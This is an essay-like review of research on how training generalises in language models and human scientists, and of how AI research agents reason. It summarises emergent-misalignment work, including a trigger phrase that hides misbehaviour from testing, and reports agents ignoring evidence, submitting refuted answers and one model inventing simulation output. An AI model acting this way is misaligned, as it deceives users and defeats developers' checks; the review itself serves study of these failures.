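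In *LLM-in-Sandbox Elicits General Agentic Intelligence*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a virtual computer for tasks that were not about programming. Without further training, strong models used it to fetch outside information, store long documents as files and write short programs to meet formatting requirements. The researchers then used RL to train models to explore the computer, with ordinary problems instead of tasks designed for agents. The benefits extended to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and following instructions. Part of the improvement comes from the tools, but skill at using a computer also transfers, because the same few operations help with many problems.

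### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The effects of narrow training can also spread in unwanted ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention it. The examples contained no discussion of ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

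On a selected set of such questions, about 20% of its answers were what the researchers call misaligned, meaning they showed hostile or harmful aims. The model asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and acted deceptively. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

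Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so further training on programming was not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code also did not have this effect when the user had asked for the code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed in that version, but the assistant was no longer harming an unsuspecting user. The model had apparently generalised from the kind of assistant that would cause such harm, rather than from the code itself.

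Betley and colleagues also trained a version on examples that were insecure only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. That model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal. A developer who did not know the phrase could test the model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

These results contradict the idea that training on a narrow task changes only performance on that task. They are weaker evidence about ability, because GPT-4o could already write a villain's speech or bad advice before the fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning changed how readily it did so. The results are still consistent with the view that training builds new skills only on the task being trained.

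The fine-tuning used the same basic objective as pre-training, which is to predict the next token. Pre-training on a vast range of text had given the model broad ability, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of one kind then changed its behaviour broadly. So narrow data do not guarantee a narrow effect either, at least when the model already connects the examples with many other things.

### What separates useful spread from damage

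More varied training data usually help, but the effect also depends on what the added data contain. Xi and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on WebShop, a shopping environment, and then on TextCraft. It scored 82.50 on TextCraft, slightly better than the 80.88 it reached with TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. But adding an environment can also make the model worse at a task it wasn't trained on. The model scored 38.30 on WebShop after training on TextCraft alone, and 23.0 after training on TextCraft and then BabyAI.

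The order of training can also matter. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA led to scores 15.63 points higher on TextCraft and 10.00 points higher on ALFWorld than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that this order acts as an easy-to-hard curriculum, because BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives very little.

Variety can increase unwanted spread too. Betley and colleagues trained models for the same number of steps and found less misalignment in those that had seen fewer different examples of insecure code. A model that sees the same few programs repeatedly can memorise them, but one that sees thousands of different programs is more likely to learn what they have in common, which in this case was a willingness to harm the user.

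Results also depend on the starting model. Training on BabyAI cut the larger Qwen model's WebShop score by nearly two-thirds but raised the smaller model's score from 15.30 to 28.36. On ALFWorld, by contrast, the smaller model's score fell from 13.19 to 4.50. No simple rule about model size fits both results. The same training environment can help one model and harm another, so a developer cannot safely assume that a result from one model will hold for the next.

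Extra training before RL can protect some abilities but weaken others. The Meta group gave one version of its model an additional stage of training on examples from several environments. Abilities covered in this stage remained stable during later RL in a different environment, but performance dropped sharply in domains it had left out.

The group had added that stage because its original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, even after extensive RL. RL strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a model that never succeeds gives it nothing to strengthen. The researchers therefore had to show the model expert demonstrations first. This suggests that much of the transfer in these experiments came from bringing out skills, such as picking a good search term, that the models had already learned from pre-training on varied text.

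All the controlled RL results reported here with full figures come from models with 3 to 8 billion weights, trained in one to five environments. The leading companies use far larger models and, in Anthropic's case, thousands of environments. With that many, a habit that works in only one environment should earn little reward overall, so training should favour habits that work in most of them. Experiments with at most five small simulations can't show whether those habits would also work on tasks unlike any in the training environments.

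## Do scientists really generalise across problems?

Training a language model on one task usually helps it only a little with others. The third premise of the argument about narrow objectives is that scientists do much better, because what they learn from one problem helps them with problems that look quite different. People who defend this premise tend to mention Newton, who was not a typical scientist. Psychologists have tested working scientists on unfamiliar problems and recorded their discussions in the laboratory. They found that some research skills carry over to neighbouring fields, but found little evidence that skills carry over to more distant ones.

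### What is supposed to carry over

A scientist might take several things from one problem to the next. The most obvious is an explanation that applies to new cases, as Newton's law of gravitation applies to the tides as well as the planets. But people can apply an explanation to new problems without becoming more versatile, as when an engineer uses Newton's law to launch a satellite without having discovered it.

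A scientist can also carry over a method, such as the controlled experiment, in which you change one factor and keep the others the same. This works for fertilisers, drugs and websites. Some people mean that scientists carry over an attitude, a readiness to give up an idea once the evidence has refuted it. Others mean a gift for analogy, seeing that a solution from one field fits a problem in another. The most ambitious claim is that scientists can find a worthwhile problem where nobody has stated one. Someone could be good at some of these and bad at others, so each needs its own evidence.

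### Solving a problem and finding one

Before anyone can train an AI system on a scientific question, somebody has to choose the system's inputs and outputs and decide how to score its answers. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call doing well by that score the "easy problem" of science, though it may take years of engineering. The "hard problem" is coming up with the question, which involves deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and which existing knowledge it must be consistent with. After that, finding the theory is a search with a definite goal. But scientists often realise halfway through that they are solving the wrong problem and go back to change it.

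One of their examples is the discovery of oxygen. Many chemists in the 18th century believed that a heated metal gave off an inflammable substance called phlogiston. But lead got heavier when they heated it slowly, which is odd if something is leaving it. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier proposed that the metal was taking something in from the air, and he eventually called that substance oxygen.

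In 1986 Donald Rose and Pat Langley published STAHLp, a program that arrived at oxygen from two statements about mercury and its calx, the substance mercury turns into when heated in air. The first statement was that mercury consists of calx and phlogiston, and the second was that calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Together they imply that calx consists of calx, phlogiston and gas, which cannot be right. The program searched for the correction that would least disturb its other statements, and added the gas to the mercury side of the first statement.

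Most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air could combine with other substances, so they did not routinely measure it. Lavoisier had to make air part of chemistry before he could include its weight in his calculations. He also had to decide which observations to trust, and there was a lot of inconclusive evidence about whether metals other than lead gained weight at all. Rose and Langley already knew the answer when they made these choices for their program and gave it two tidy statements to start from.

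STAHLp follows an idea of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Simon argued in a 1973 paper that discovery has a logic, because scientists search through possible hypotheses in much the same way as people solve ordinary problems. He was replying to the philosopher Karl Popper, who had argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that there is no logical method for having new ideas. In Popper's view, logic applies when scientists test those ideas, as when a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

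These views lead to different versions of the third premise. If Simon is right, scientists generalise because the same methods of search work on many kinds of problem, and a program with those methods could generalise too. If Popper is right, scientists can apply the discipline of testing across fields, but there is no general method of having ideas.

Battleday and Gershman think Simon only described how to solve a problem that someone has already stated in the right terms. A follower of Simon could answer that finding a problem is also a search. For example, Kulkarni and Simon proposed that scientists investigate anything surprising, which would lead them to new problems. But a result can surprise only someone who expected something else, and scientists get those expectations from knowing their field. The rule of investigating surprises may therefore be of little use to a newcomer, even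 though it sounds general.

Success at the easy problem can depend on a clever answer to the hard one. Biologists originally wanted to explain the whole process by which a chain of amino acids folds into a protein. The designers of AlphaFold 2 decided to predict only the final shape. This let them use the plentiful data on the sequences of related proteins, which contain a lot of information about the shape but little about the process. But the system does not model folding itself, so it is poor at predicting things such as the effect of a new mutation.

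Battleday and Gershman concluded in 2024 that humans were the only intelligent systems able to solve the hard problem. AI has advanced enormously since then, but the claim about humans also needs evidence. Most of their evidence is historical, and neither Lavoisier nor Newton was a typical scientist. As they point out, graduate students also have to find problems, but students usually look within one field and have an adviser to teach them what matters there.

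### How far research skills travel

In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) tested which research skills scientists from different specialties share. They recruited four psychology professors who studied memory, six who worked on social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates from a range of subjects. Everyone worked on the same unsolved problem from memory research, which was why people remember things better when they spread out their practice. Schunn and Anderson described two theories and asked the participants to find out whether either was right.

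According to one theory, we link memories to the surroundings and mood in which we form them, and spreading out practice links them to a wider range of both. According to the other, the mind uses the gaps between encounters with a piece of information to estimate how long it will need that information, and forgets more slowly when the gaps are long. The participants ran experiments in a simulated laboratory that calculated the results from a model of memory. They could vary six things, including the gap between practice sessions and the delay before the test.

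The table shows how the groups did. Comparing two practice sessions with three, for example, is a poor choice of values, because comparing two with five would show any effect more clearly. An experiment was uninformative if its scores were all above 90% or all below 10%, which made differences hard to see.

| | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Students with higher maths scores | Students with lower maths scores |
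|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories when designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of poor choices of values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged a theory by opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Ran an uninformative experiment | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

The other psychologists did as well as the memory researchers on the ten general skills that Schunn and Anderson measured, and both groups did far better than the students. General reasoning ability does not easily explain this gap, because students with higher maths scores did only slightly better overall than other students.

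The memory researchers did better where the task required knowledge of memory. They knew, for example, that results often depend on the type of memory test, so they were more likely to try several types. All four memory researchers rejected the theory about surroundings, which was wrong in the simulation, but a much smaller share of the other participants did. The other psychologists had carried over their methods but were less likely to reach the right answer.

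This is good evidence for a modest version of the third premise. It tests generalisation only between related fields, since all ten professors were psychologists, although Schunn and Anderson point out that social and memory researchers go to different conferences and have different theories and many different methods. With groups this small, the experiment could also have missed real differences between the two kinds of professor. None of the students had taken a course in psychological research methods, so part of the gap between students and professors may come from a few months of teaching.

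Schunn and Anderson also describe two earlier experiments. In 1983 Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet ministry of agriculture and had to increase crop production. Political scientists who specialised in other regions, like specialists in the Soviet Union, analysed the problem at length and then proposed a few abstract solutions. Chemists, like undergraduates, spent little time on analysis and proposed many concrete solutions. The chemists' training made no visible difference, although they may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them.

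In 1993 Schraagen asked people to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as specialists in the senses, but their designs, though logical, often would not have worked for practical reasons. This task was closer to engineering than to science, which may have put some participants at a disadvantage.

Less seems to carry over to more distant fields. This fits what psychologists have found about experts in general. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter of a review by the US National Academies, concludes that general abilities and strategies do not fully explain why experts outperform novices. Experts' extensive knowledge of their subject also affects what they notice and how they organise it. Schunn and Anderson think science may be a partial exception. A chess master can recognise familiar positions, but a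 researcher's problems are new by definition, so general methods should matter more.

### Analogies from distant fields

Stories about great discoveries often feature an idea from a different field. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested how easily people use such ideas. They gave participants a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in their path. Weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

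Only about 8% of people found this solution without help. In one experiment, participants first memorised three stories. In one of them, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined and a large force would set off the mines. The general sends small groups down different roads, and they all reach the fortress at the same time.

When participants received a hint that one of the stories might help with the medical puzzle, 11 of 12 (92%) solved it. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 (20%) did. Two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they had not considered using the stories. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped significantly.

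The two groups remembered the general's story equally well, so the people without the hint had the information they needed, but most of them did not notice that it was relevant. Similarly, the language models that failed to recognise gravitational forces in a list of unlabelled numbers had learned the relevant law but did not apply it.

Analogies can also mislead. In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak asked people to solve the general's problem themselves before they saw the medical one. Ten of the 24 people who suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another, then proposed spreading the radiation over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. This would not work because the rays would still affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Bilalic et al. (2010) found that expert chess players can also get stuck on their first idea, even while they believe they are looking for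 alternatives.

People who have seen several examples may form a general rule and apply it more successfully than any single example. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) investigated when people form such rules. If people learn this way, how broadly they can generalise depends partly on how varied their experience has been, much as it does for language models.

Scientists know far more about their subjects than students in an experiment do, so they might be better at finding distant analogies. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. In *How scientists think*, he counted 99 analogies in 16 laboratory meetings. Forty were within a single organism, such as a comparison between HIV in its natural setting and a version made in the laboratory, and 57 were between different organisms.

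Only two of the analogies came from outside biology. In one, a scientist likened a chance result from a DNA-copying technique to a monkey typing Shakespeare. The scientists used both to explain something to colleagues, not to suggest a hypothesis.

These biologists used about six analogies per meeting, but hardly ever distant ones. Famous examples of distant analogies may be misleading. Dunbar notes that some historians doubt that comparing the atom to the solar system played any part in Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the atom's structure. Scientists also forget how they reached their conclusions. A week after one discovery, Dunbar asked the researcher how it had happened, and the researcher did not recall the analogies that Dunbar had on tape.

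Dunbar's count covers only one field, in which useful comparisons are readily available, and leaves out analogies that people thought of outside the meetings. One distant analogy could matter more to science than many ordinary ones, but if distant analogies are this rare, they cannot explain how most scientists move from one problem to the next.

### Giving up a wrong idea

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason published an experiment on whether people try to refute their own ideas, a habit Popper thought essential to science. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. When they felt sure of the rule, they announced it.

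The rule is that the numbers increase, so 1, 2, 3 and 5, 17, 90 both fit. Many people guess instead that it is even numbers going up by two. They propose sets such as 8, 10, 12, and the answer is always yes. They can discover their mistake only by proposing a set that breaks their own rule. Just 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule.

The task became a standard example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits one's belief rather than evidence that could refute it. But proposing sets that fit your guess can sometimes show that it is wrong. If the rule had been even numbers going up by two and staying below 20, the set 22, 24, 26 would have refuted the guess. Testing only sets that fit the guess fails in Wason's task because the true rule is broader than the guess. Since nobody knows this in advance, it makes sense to try both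 sets that fit the guess and sets that don't.

Mahoney and DeMonbreun (1977), in *Psychology of the scientist*, compared scientists with Protestant ministers on a problem of this kind. The scientists were no better than the ministers at looking for evidence against their own guesses, though we would expect them to be better if the habit of testing carried over from their work.

Scientists behave differently in their own laboratories. Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker analysed four meetings of an immunology laboratory, which covered 70 experimental conditions. The results of 18 had surprised the researchers. Ten of these results contradicted the researchers' hypothesis, and eight of those ten led to a new one. Surprising results prompted 176 exchanges at the meetings, compared with 23 for expected results.

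The researchers did ignore some surprises, which came early in a project and contradicted only a minor assumption, not a central belief of the field. Dunbar points out that participants in a psychology experiment are in much the same position, because they have only just started and their guesses rest on no deeper theory.

Experience may matter too. A researcher's blog post, *how real science labs work* (2014), quotes Dunbar's finding that less experienced scientists were more willing to hold on to a hypothesis than more experienced ones. Scientists may learn from experience that surprises in their field are common and worth following up. If they learn to give up wrong ideas this way, we should not expect them to do it automatically when they work on a number puzzle.

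### What happens when researchers change fields

A more direct test of the third premise is how well scientists do after moving to a new topic. Ryan Hill and colleagues studied this in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025. According to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*, they analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents and found that the impact of researchers' work fell steeply when they changed fields, and fell more the further they moved from their earlier work. This penalty appeared across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, and it has grown over time.

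If scientists could take all their ability with them, we would expect a much smaller penalty. But impact is only a rough guide to ability. Newcomers to a field may do good work that gets little attention because nobody there knows them. Some researchers may also move because their earlier work was going badly. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The expert reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis, and thought the paper should have explored the benefits of changing direction more.

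The study also compares researchers' distant work with work closer to their own field. To measure how much they carry over, we would have to compare them with people who enter the new field with no research experience. A physicist who moves into biology may do worse than before and still do far better than a beginner, so the penalty shows only that transfer between fields is incomplete.

The result is also an average, so if one move in a thousand leads to a major discovery, changing fields could be very valuable to science even though it usually harms the researcher's record. *Nature* argued in an editorial that institutions should encourage researchers to explore new fields, which would make sense if these moves harm individual researchers but benefit everyone.

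### Science has narrow targets too

Part of the pivot penalty may come from how science rewards people. Universities often judge scientists by their publications and citations, so Goodhart's law applies to them just as it does to the AI systems they are supposed to contrast with. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath argued in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) that poor methods can spread even if nobody cheats, because careless work produces papers faster. If the laboratories that publish most also train the most new researchers, their methods will become more common.

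AI may strengthen this pressure. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes an analysis by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who didn't and advanced faster in their careers, but the AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

Scientists also overgeneralise from their results. *Generalization Bias in Science* (Peters, Krauss and Braganza, 2022) collects evidence of this, mainly from psychology. In one survey of 223 articles, about 94% of the studies had tested only people in Western countries, yet 76% of the studies drew general conclusions. In another survey of 1,149 articles, 89% contained at least one unqualified statement about a whole category, such as introverts or women. Articles with small samples were as likely to contain such statements as articles with large ones.

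Someone could object that these statements carry an unspoken "other things being equal". Peters and colleagues answer that the many scientists who criticise such statements would then have no reason to. They think most of the authors overgeneralise without meaning to, because nobody can keep track of every exception, and that pressure to publish makes the tendency worse.

Scientists seem to claim too often that their results hold everywhere. This is a different problem from that of Gick and Holyoak's participants, who too rarely used what they knew in a new situation. But the search for explanations, one of the main things that scientists are supposed to offer as a model for AI, may help people generalise and also lead them to overgeneralise. Peters and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to sort objects into categories. Those who had to explain the categories were better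 at sorting new objects that fitted the pattern, but worse at handling exceptions.

### Generality as a property of communities

Scientists as a group can solve a very wide range of problems, but individual scientists don't need to be versatile, because different people can work on different problems and share what they learn.

Shared records help with the step at which most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed, noticing that something they knew was relevant. When the biologists in Dunbar's study wanted to know what a gene did, they could search a database for genes with similar sequences. A scientist who studies malaria might find that clams have a similar gene, whose function other biologists had already worked out. Of the 57 analogies between different organisms, 31 came from such searches. The scientist still had to judge whether the comparison made sense, but did not have to come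 up with it unaided.

Colleagues also correct one another. At one meeting at an HIV laboratory, a researcher drew 11 conclusions from his results, and the others restricted, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. In the same laboratory, about 30% of inferences involved more than one person, with different people supplying different premises.

Dunbar recorded a discovery that happened this way. A researcher was studying two types of immune cell, one that causes a disease of the heart and another that causes a disease of the joints. He expected each type to go to its own organ, but found both types in both places. The head of the laboratory asked what the cells had in common, and the researcher remembered a colleague's experiments. The group worked out together that one mechanism lets the cells into an organ and another starts the disease. Everyone had assumed there was only one mechanism.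 When Dunbar interviewed him later, the researcher did not remember that the others had shared in the reasoning.

Battleday and Gershman say the scientific community also plays a part in the hard problem, since scientists judge at laboratory meetings and conferences whether a problem is worth solving. But the community does not correct every error. The articles with overgeneralised claims appeared in academic journals, and the community also created the competition for publications.

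No single person does all of the work in science, as with the freelance projects, so it would be fairer to compare a model with one scientist, or a group of AI agents with a laboratory. If criticism and shared records account for much of science's breadth, then what machine learning lacks, according to the fourth premise, may lie partly in how AI systems work together, and not only in how developers train each one.

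### Is rare transfer still more than machines showed?

A defender of the third premise could accept all of this and reply that even slow or rare transfer is more than machines have shown. One person found the law of gravitation, while a transformer trained on ten million solar systems did not. The psychologists in Schunn and Anderson's experiment designed sound studies in an area where they had published little or nothing, but Xi and colleagues' agents improved very little outside the environment they trained on.

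The reply is somewhat persuasive, but these comparisons between people and machines are unequal. The psychologists had earned their doctorates an average of 13 years earlier and moved only to a neighbouring area. The agents were small models trained on a single task, and the other tasks were often very different from it. The orbit transformer had learned only about orbits, whereas Newton knew a great deal of mathematics and physics. Machines also no longer lag behind people on every test of learning. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than successful human players typically did.

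The defender's claim that people can find new problems is better supported, since many people do this for a living. But the experiments described here offer little evidence that this ability carries over from one field to another. Wason, Gick and Holyoak, and Schunn and Anderson all gave participants a problem that somebody had already stated. Dunbar watched scientists change the question they were asking, but they were working in their own field with help from colleagues.

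## Do AI research agents reason as scientists should?

An AI research agent is a language model that plans research and carries it out with tools. Like a scientist, it can reach a correct conclusion for a bad reason. It might recall the answer from its training or work it out from a list of options, without learning anything from the data. Scoring only the final answer would not reveal this, and the agent might fail on a new question whose answer was not in its training. Some researchers have therefore begun to study how agents reach their answers. They read the agents' records, edit the data to see whether the answers change, or compare the agents' stated beliefs with what probability theory requires.

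### Turning an agent's record into a diagram

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on problems from eight scientific domains. Some problems, such as setting up a molecular simulation, follow a known procedure. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent must find out which ions are in a small sample of a solution. It can add reagents, watch for colour changes, filter out solids and hold the solution in a flame, but the sample can run out.

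The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The agents did well on guided procedures, but even the best one scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the ion problem and of a similar problem about identifying molecules.

To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers turned 626 records into diagrams. Each point in a diagram is a step, such as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement about the evidence or a commitment to an answer. Arrows run from a test to the evidence it produced, from evidence to the judgement that uses it, and from an old hypothesis to the one that replaces it. The researchers then searched the diagrams for patterns such as untested claims, which are hypotheses with no arrow to a test, and ignored evidence, which no later step uses.

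The table shows the percentage of records that contain each pattern.

| Pattern | All records | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Untested claim | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No change of hypothesis | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Change of hypothesis after a refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

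In one record, Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and proposed an isopropyl ester. A simulation predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the experiment had found three. The model wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. In another record, it obtained a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, but guessed at structures one by one without using the list.

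### What counts as ignored evidence

The 68% figure is the share of records in which the agent ignored at least one result, not the share of evidence that the agents ignored. An agent that runs 30 tests and uses 29 of the results counts the same as one that uses none. This may be why Sonnet 4.5, which made the most tool calls, has the highest rate of ignored evidence even though it was the most likely to revise a hypothesis after it was refuted.

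Sonnet 4.5 also did the coding, and its instructions may have raised the figure further. It had to label every tool result as evidence, which would include a routine message confirming that a file had copied correctly. It also had to leave out an arrow whenever it was unsure, and a missing arrow makes evidence count as ignored. The figure was 82% on problems with a known procedure, where routine messages are probably common, and 60% on problems that called for hypotheses.

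Three experts checked the coding of 25 records and agreed with the model 95.7% of the time. But they were judging labels and arrows the model had already supplied, so they probably caught wrong arrows more reliably than missing ones.

An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to change it, so the 71% of records with no change of hypothesis are not all failures. Rarely testing one hypothesis in several ways is harder to justify, at least in the ion problem, where different ions can react alike and a single test may not distinguish them.

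### The model and the scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked what makes an agent succeed. They gave each model short questions about the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires, estimated its abilities from the answers, and used those estimates to predict its success on the full problems. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained. The domain and difficulty of the problem accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

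The researchers conclude that better scaffolds won't repair the reasoning and that developers will have to change how they train the models. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the model states its actions, so the result is narrower than the conclusion suggests. Changing the scaffold greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

A further experiment supports their conclusion. The researchers started some agents partway through a run that had already succeeded. On a machine-learning problem, the first one or two steps were enough to help. On the ion and molecule problems, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. When they received nearly all of a failed run, they succeeded at most 12% of the time, so they rarely recovered from another agent's mistakes.

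Stronger models may do better. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) gave several models the same tools for recording, refining and merging hypotheses. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refined its hypotheses at most once, while more capable models kept developing theirs and reached a verdict on each one. Each model had only three runs, however, and the tools may encourage habits that the models would not show without them.

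### Editing the data

A written record may not show what produced an answer. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) avoided this problem by changing the data and checking whether the answer changed. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a biology benchmark built on published studies that measured gene activity in individual cells. A simple statistic calculated from the data gives the right answer to each question.

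One question is which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The answer is PECAM1, because of the four genes, its activity is the most elevated in endothelial cells compared with other cells. Zhang and Li made three edited versions of the data and ran each agent on all three. The table shows the results of 16 runs on this question.

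| Version of the data | What changed | Answer the data support | Answers in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| Evidence kept | Cells and genes in a new order, cells renamed | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| Evidence withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None | 16 PECAM1, 3 of them with a warning that the data could not decide |
| Evidence reversed | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped in every cell | PAX7 | 5 PAX7, 11 PECAM1 |

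After the deletion, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose PECAM1 as "the only option left", an answer that would have scored full marks on the benchmark.

Zhang and Li's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, counts a correct answer only if the agent also passes two tests. When the evidence is removed, the agent must change its answer or report that the data are inconclusive. When the evidence supports the opposite answer, the agent must switch to it. All 16 runs got the tendon question right, but only three runs, all by Claude Haiku 4.5, passed both tests, so the evidence-grounded accuracy is 19%.

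This table gives the results for all 18 questions as percentages. In the runs without data, the agents saw only the question and a short background.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
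| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

On average, the three Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it, so the data helped with only about one question in eight. Their average evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Haiku, the least accurate model, scored highest on this measure, partly because it sometimes changed its answer after the data was withdrawn, without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule requiring such a report, every agent scored between 17 and 28%.

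Zhang and Li tested whether the agents had failed to follow the data because they couldn't analyse them. They took the ten questions about particular genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, in both the data and the question. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while their accuracy with data hardly changed. With the names hidden, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So they could analyse the data, but the familiar names had apparently stopped them from acting on the analysis.

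The agents struggled mainly with analysis on four invented genetics problems, for which they had little to remember. When the data was edited, their answers changed to match about as often as two runs on the same data agreed, but the answers were usually wrong. Opus 5.5 solved 42% of the unedited problems and Haiku solved none.

### When is it right to keep the old answer?

A biologist who saw PAX7 active in endothelial cells might also decide that the file was wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, shows when this is reasonable. For two rival explanations A and B,

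new odds of A over B = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true) / (chance of the evidence if B is true).

Suppose one data file in 1,000 has two gene labels swapped, and the chance that biologists are wrong about both PECAM1 and PAX7 is one in 100,000. These numbers are invented, but the second should certainly be much smaller than the first. Either explanation would produce the reversed data, so the fraction on the right is 1 and the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of swapped labels. The agent should keep PECAM1 and report that something is wrong with the file. The question also asks which gene researchers *used*, and an altered file is weak evidence about that.

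The agents' results after a withdrawal are also partly excusable. The other three genes are well-known markers of other kinds of cell, so an agent that has to choose can reasonably pick PECAM1 by elimination. When Zhang and Li let agents answer that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose the original answer less than half as often after a withdrawal, and their accuracy on intact data did not change.

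But prior knowledge does not fully justify the agents' behavior. Most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict, and a careful scientist would have. The agents also did only slightly better when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary. For example, some edits changed which cell type was more common, which gives little reason to suspect the file. The agents followed these edits 67% of the time, compared with 61% for all reversals.

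### Updating beliefs when the problem is explicit

Language models can apply Bayes' rule well. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested them in ProteinWorld, a set of made-up laboratories with invented names, so that models cannot answer from memory. Each laboratory has eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model receives a starting probability for each class, a full description of how likely each result is, and the results so far. It must then give the updated probability of each class and choose the next experiment.

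Suppose a protein is equally likely to belong to class A or class B, and a test is positive for 80% of class A and 20% of class B. One positive result multiplies the odds of A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which makes the probability of A 80%. A second positive result raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

Filbry and colleagues compared five openly available models with an ideal agent that always follows the rule. When the models had to answer at once, the probability they gave to the true class after six experiments was more than 30 percentage points below the ideal agent's. Three of the models can also reason at length before they answer. When they did, their probabilities were almost exactly right, and Google's Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the ideal agent did.

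In a harder version, no exact formula gives the chance of each result, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, so it made up the output. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the ideal agent.

The models were less reliable across separate conversations. Someone who gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5 should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first happens, and 50 cents for the same kind of ticket on the second. Only one ticket will pay out, so they will lose ten cents whatever happens. Filbry and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in most of their tests when they asked related forecasting questions in separate chats. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent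 in only 10% of cases. A research project may run over many sessions, so Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents keep a written record of their beliefs.

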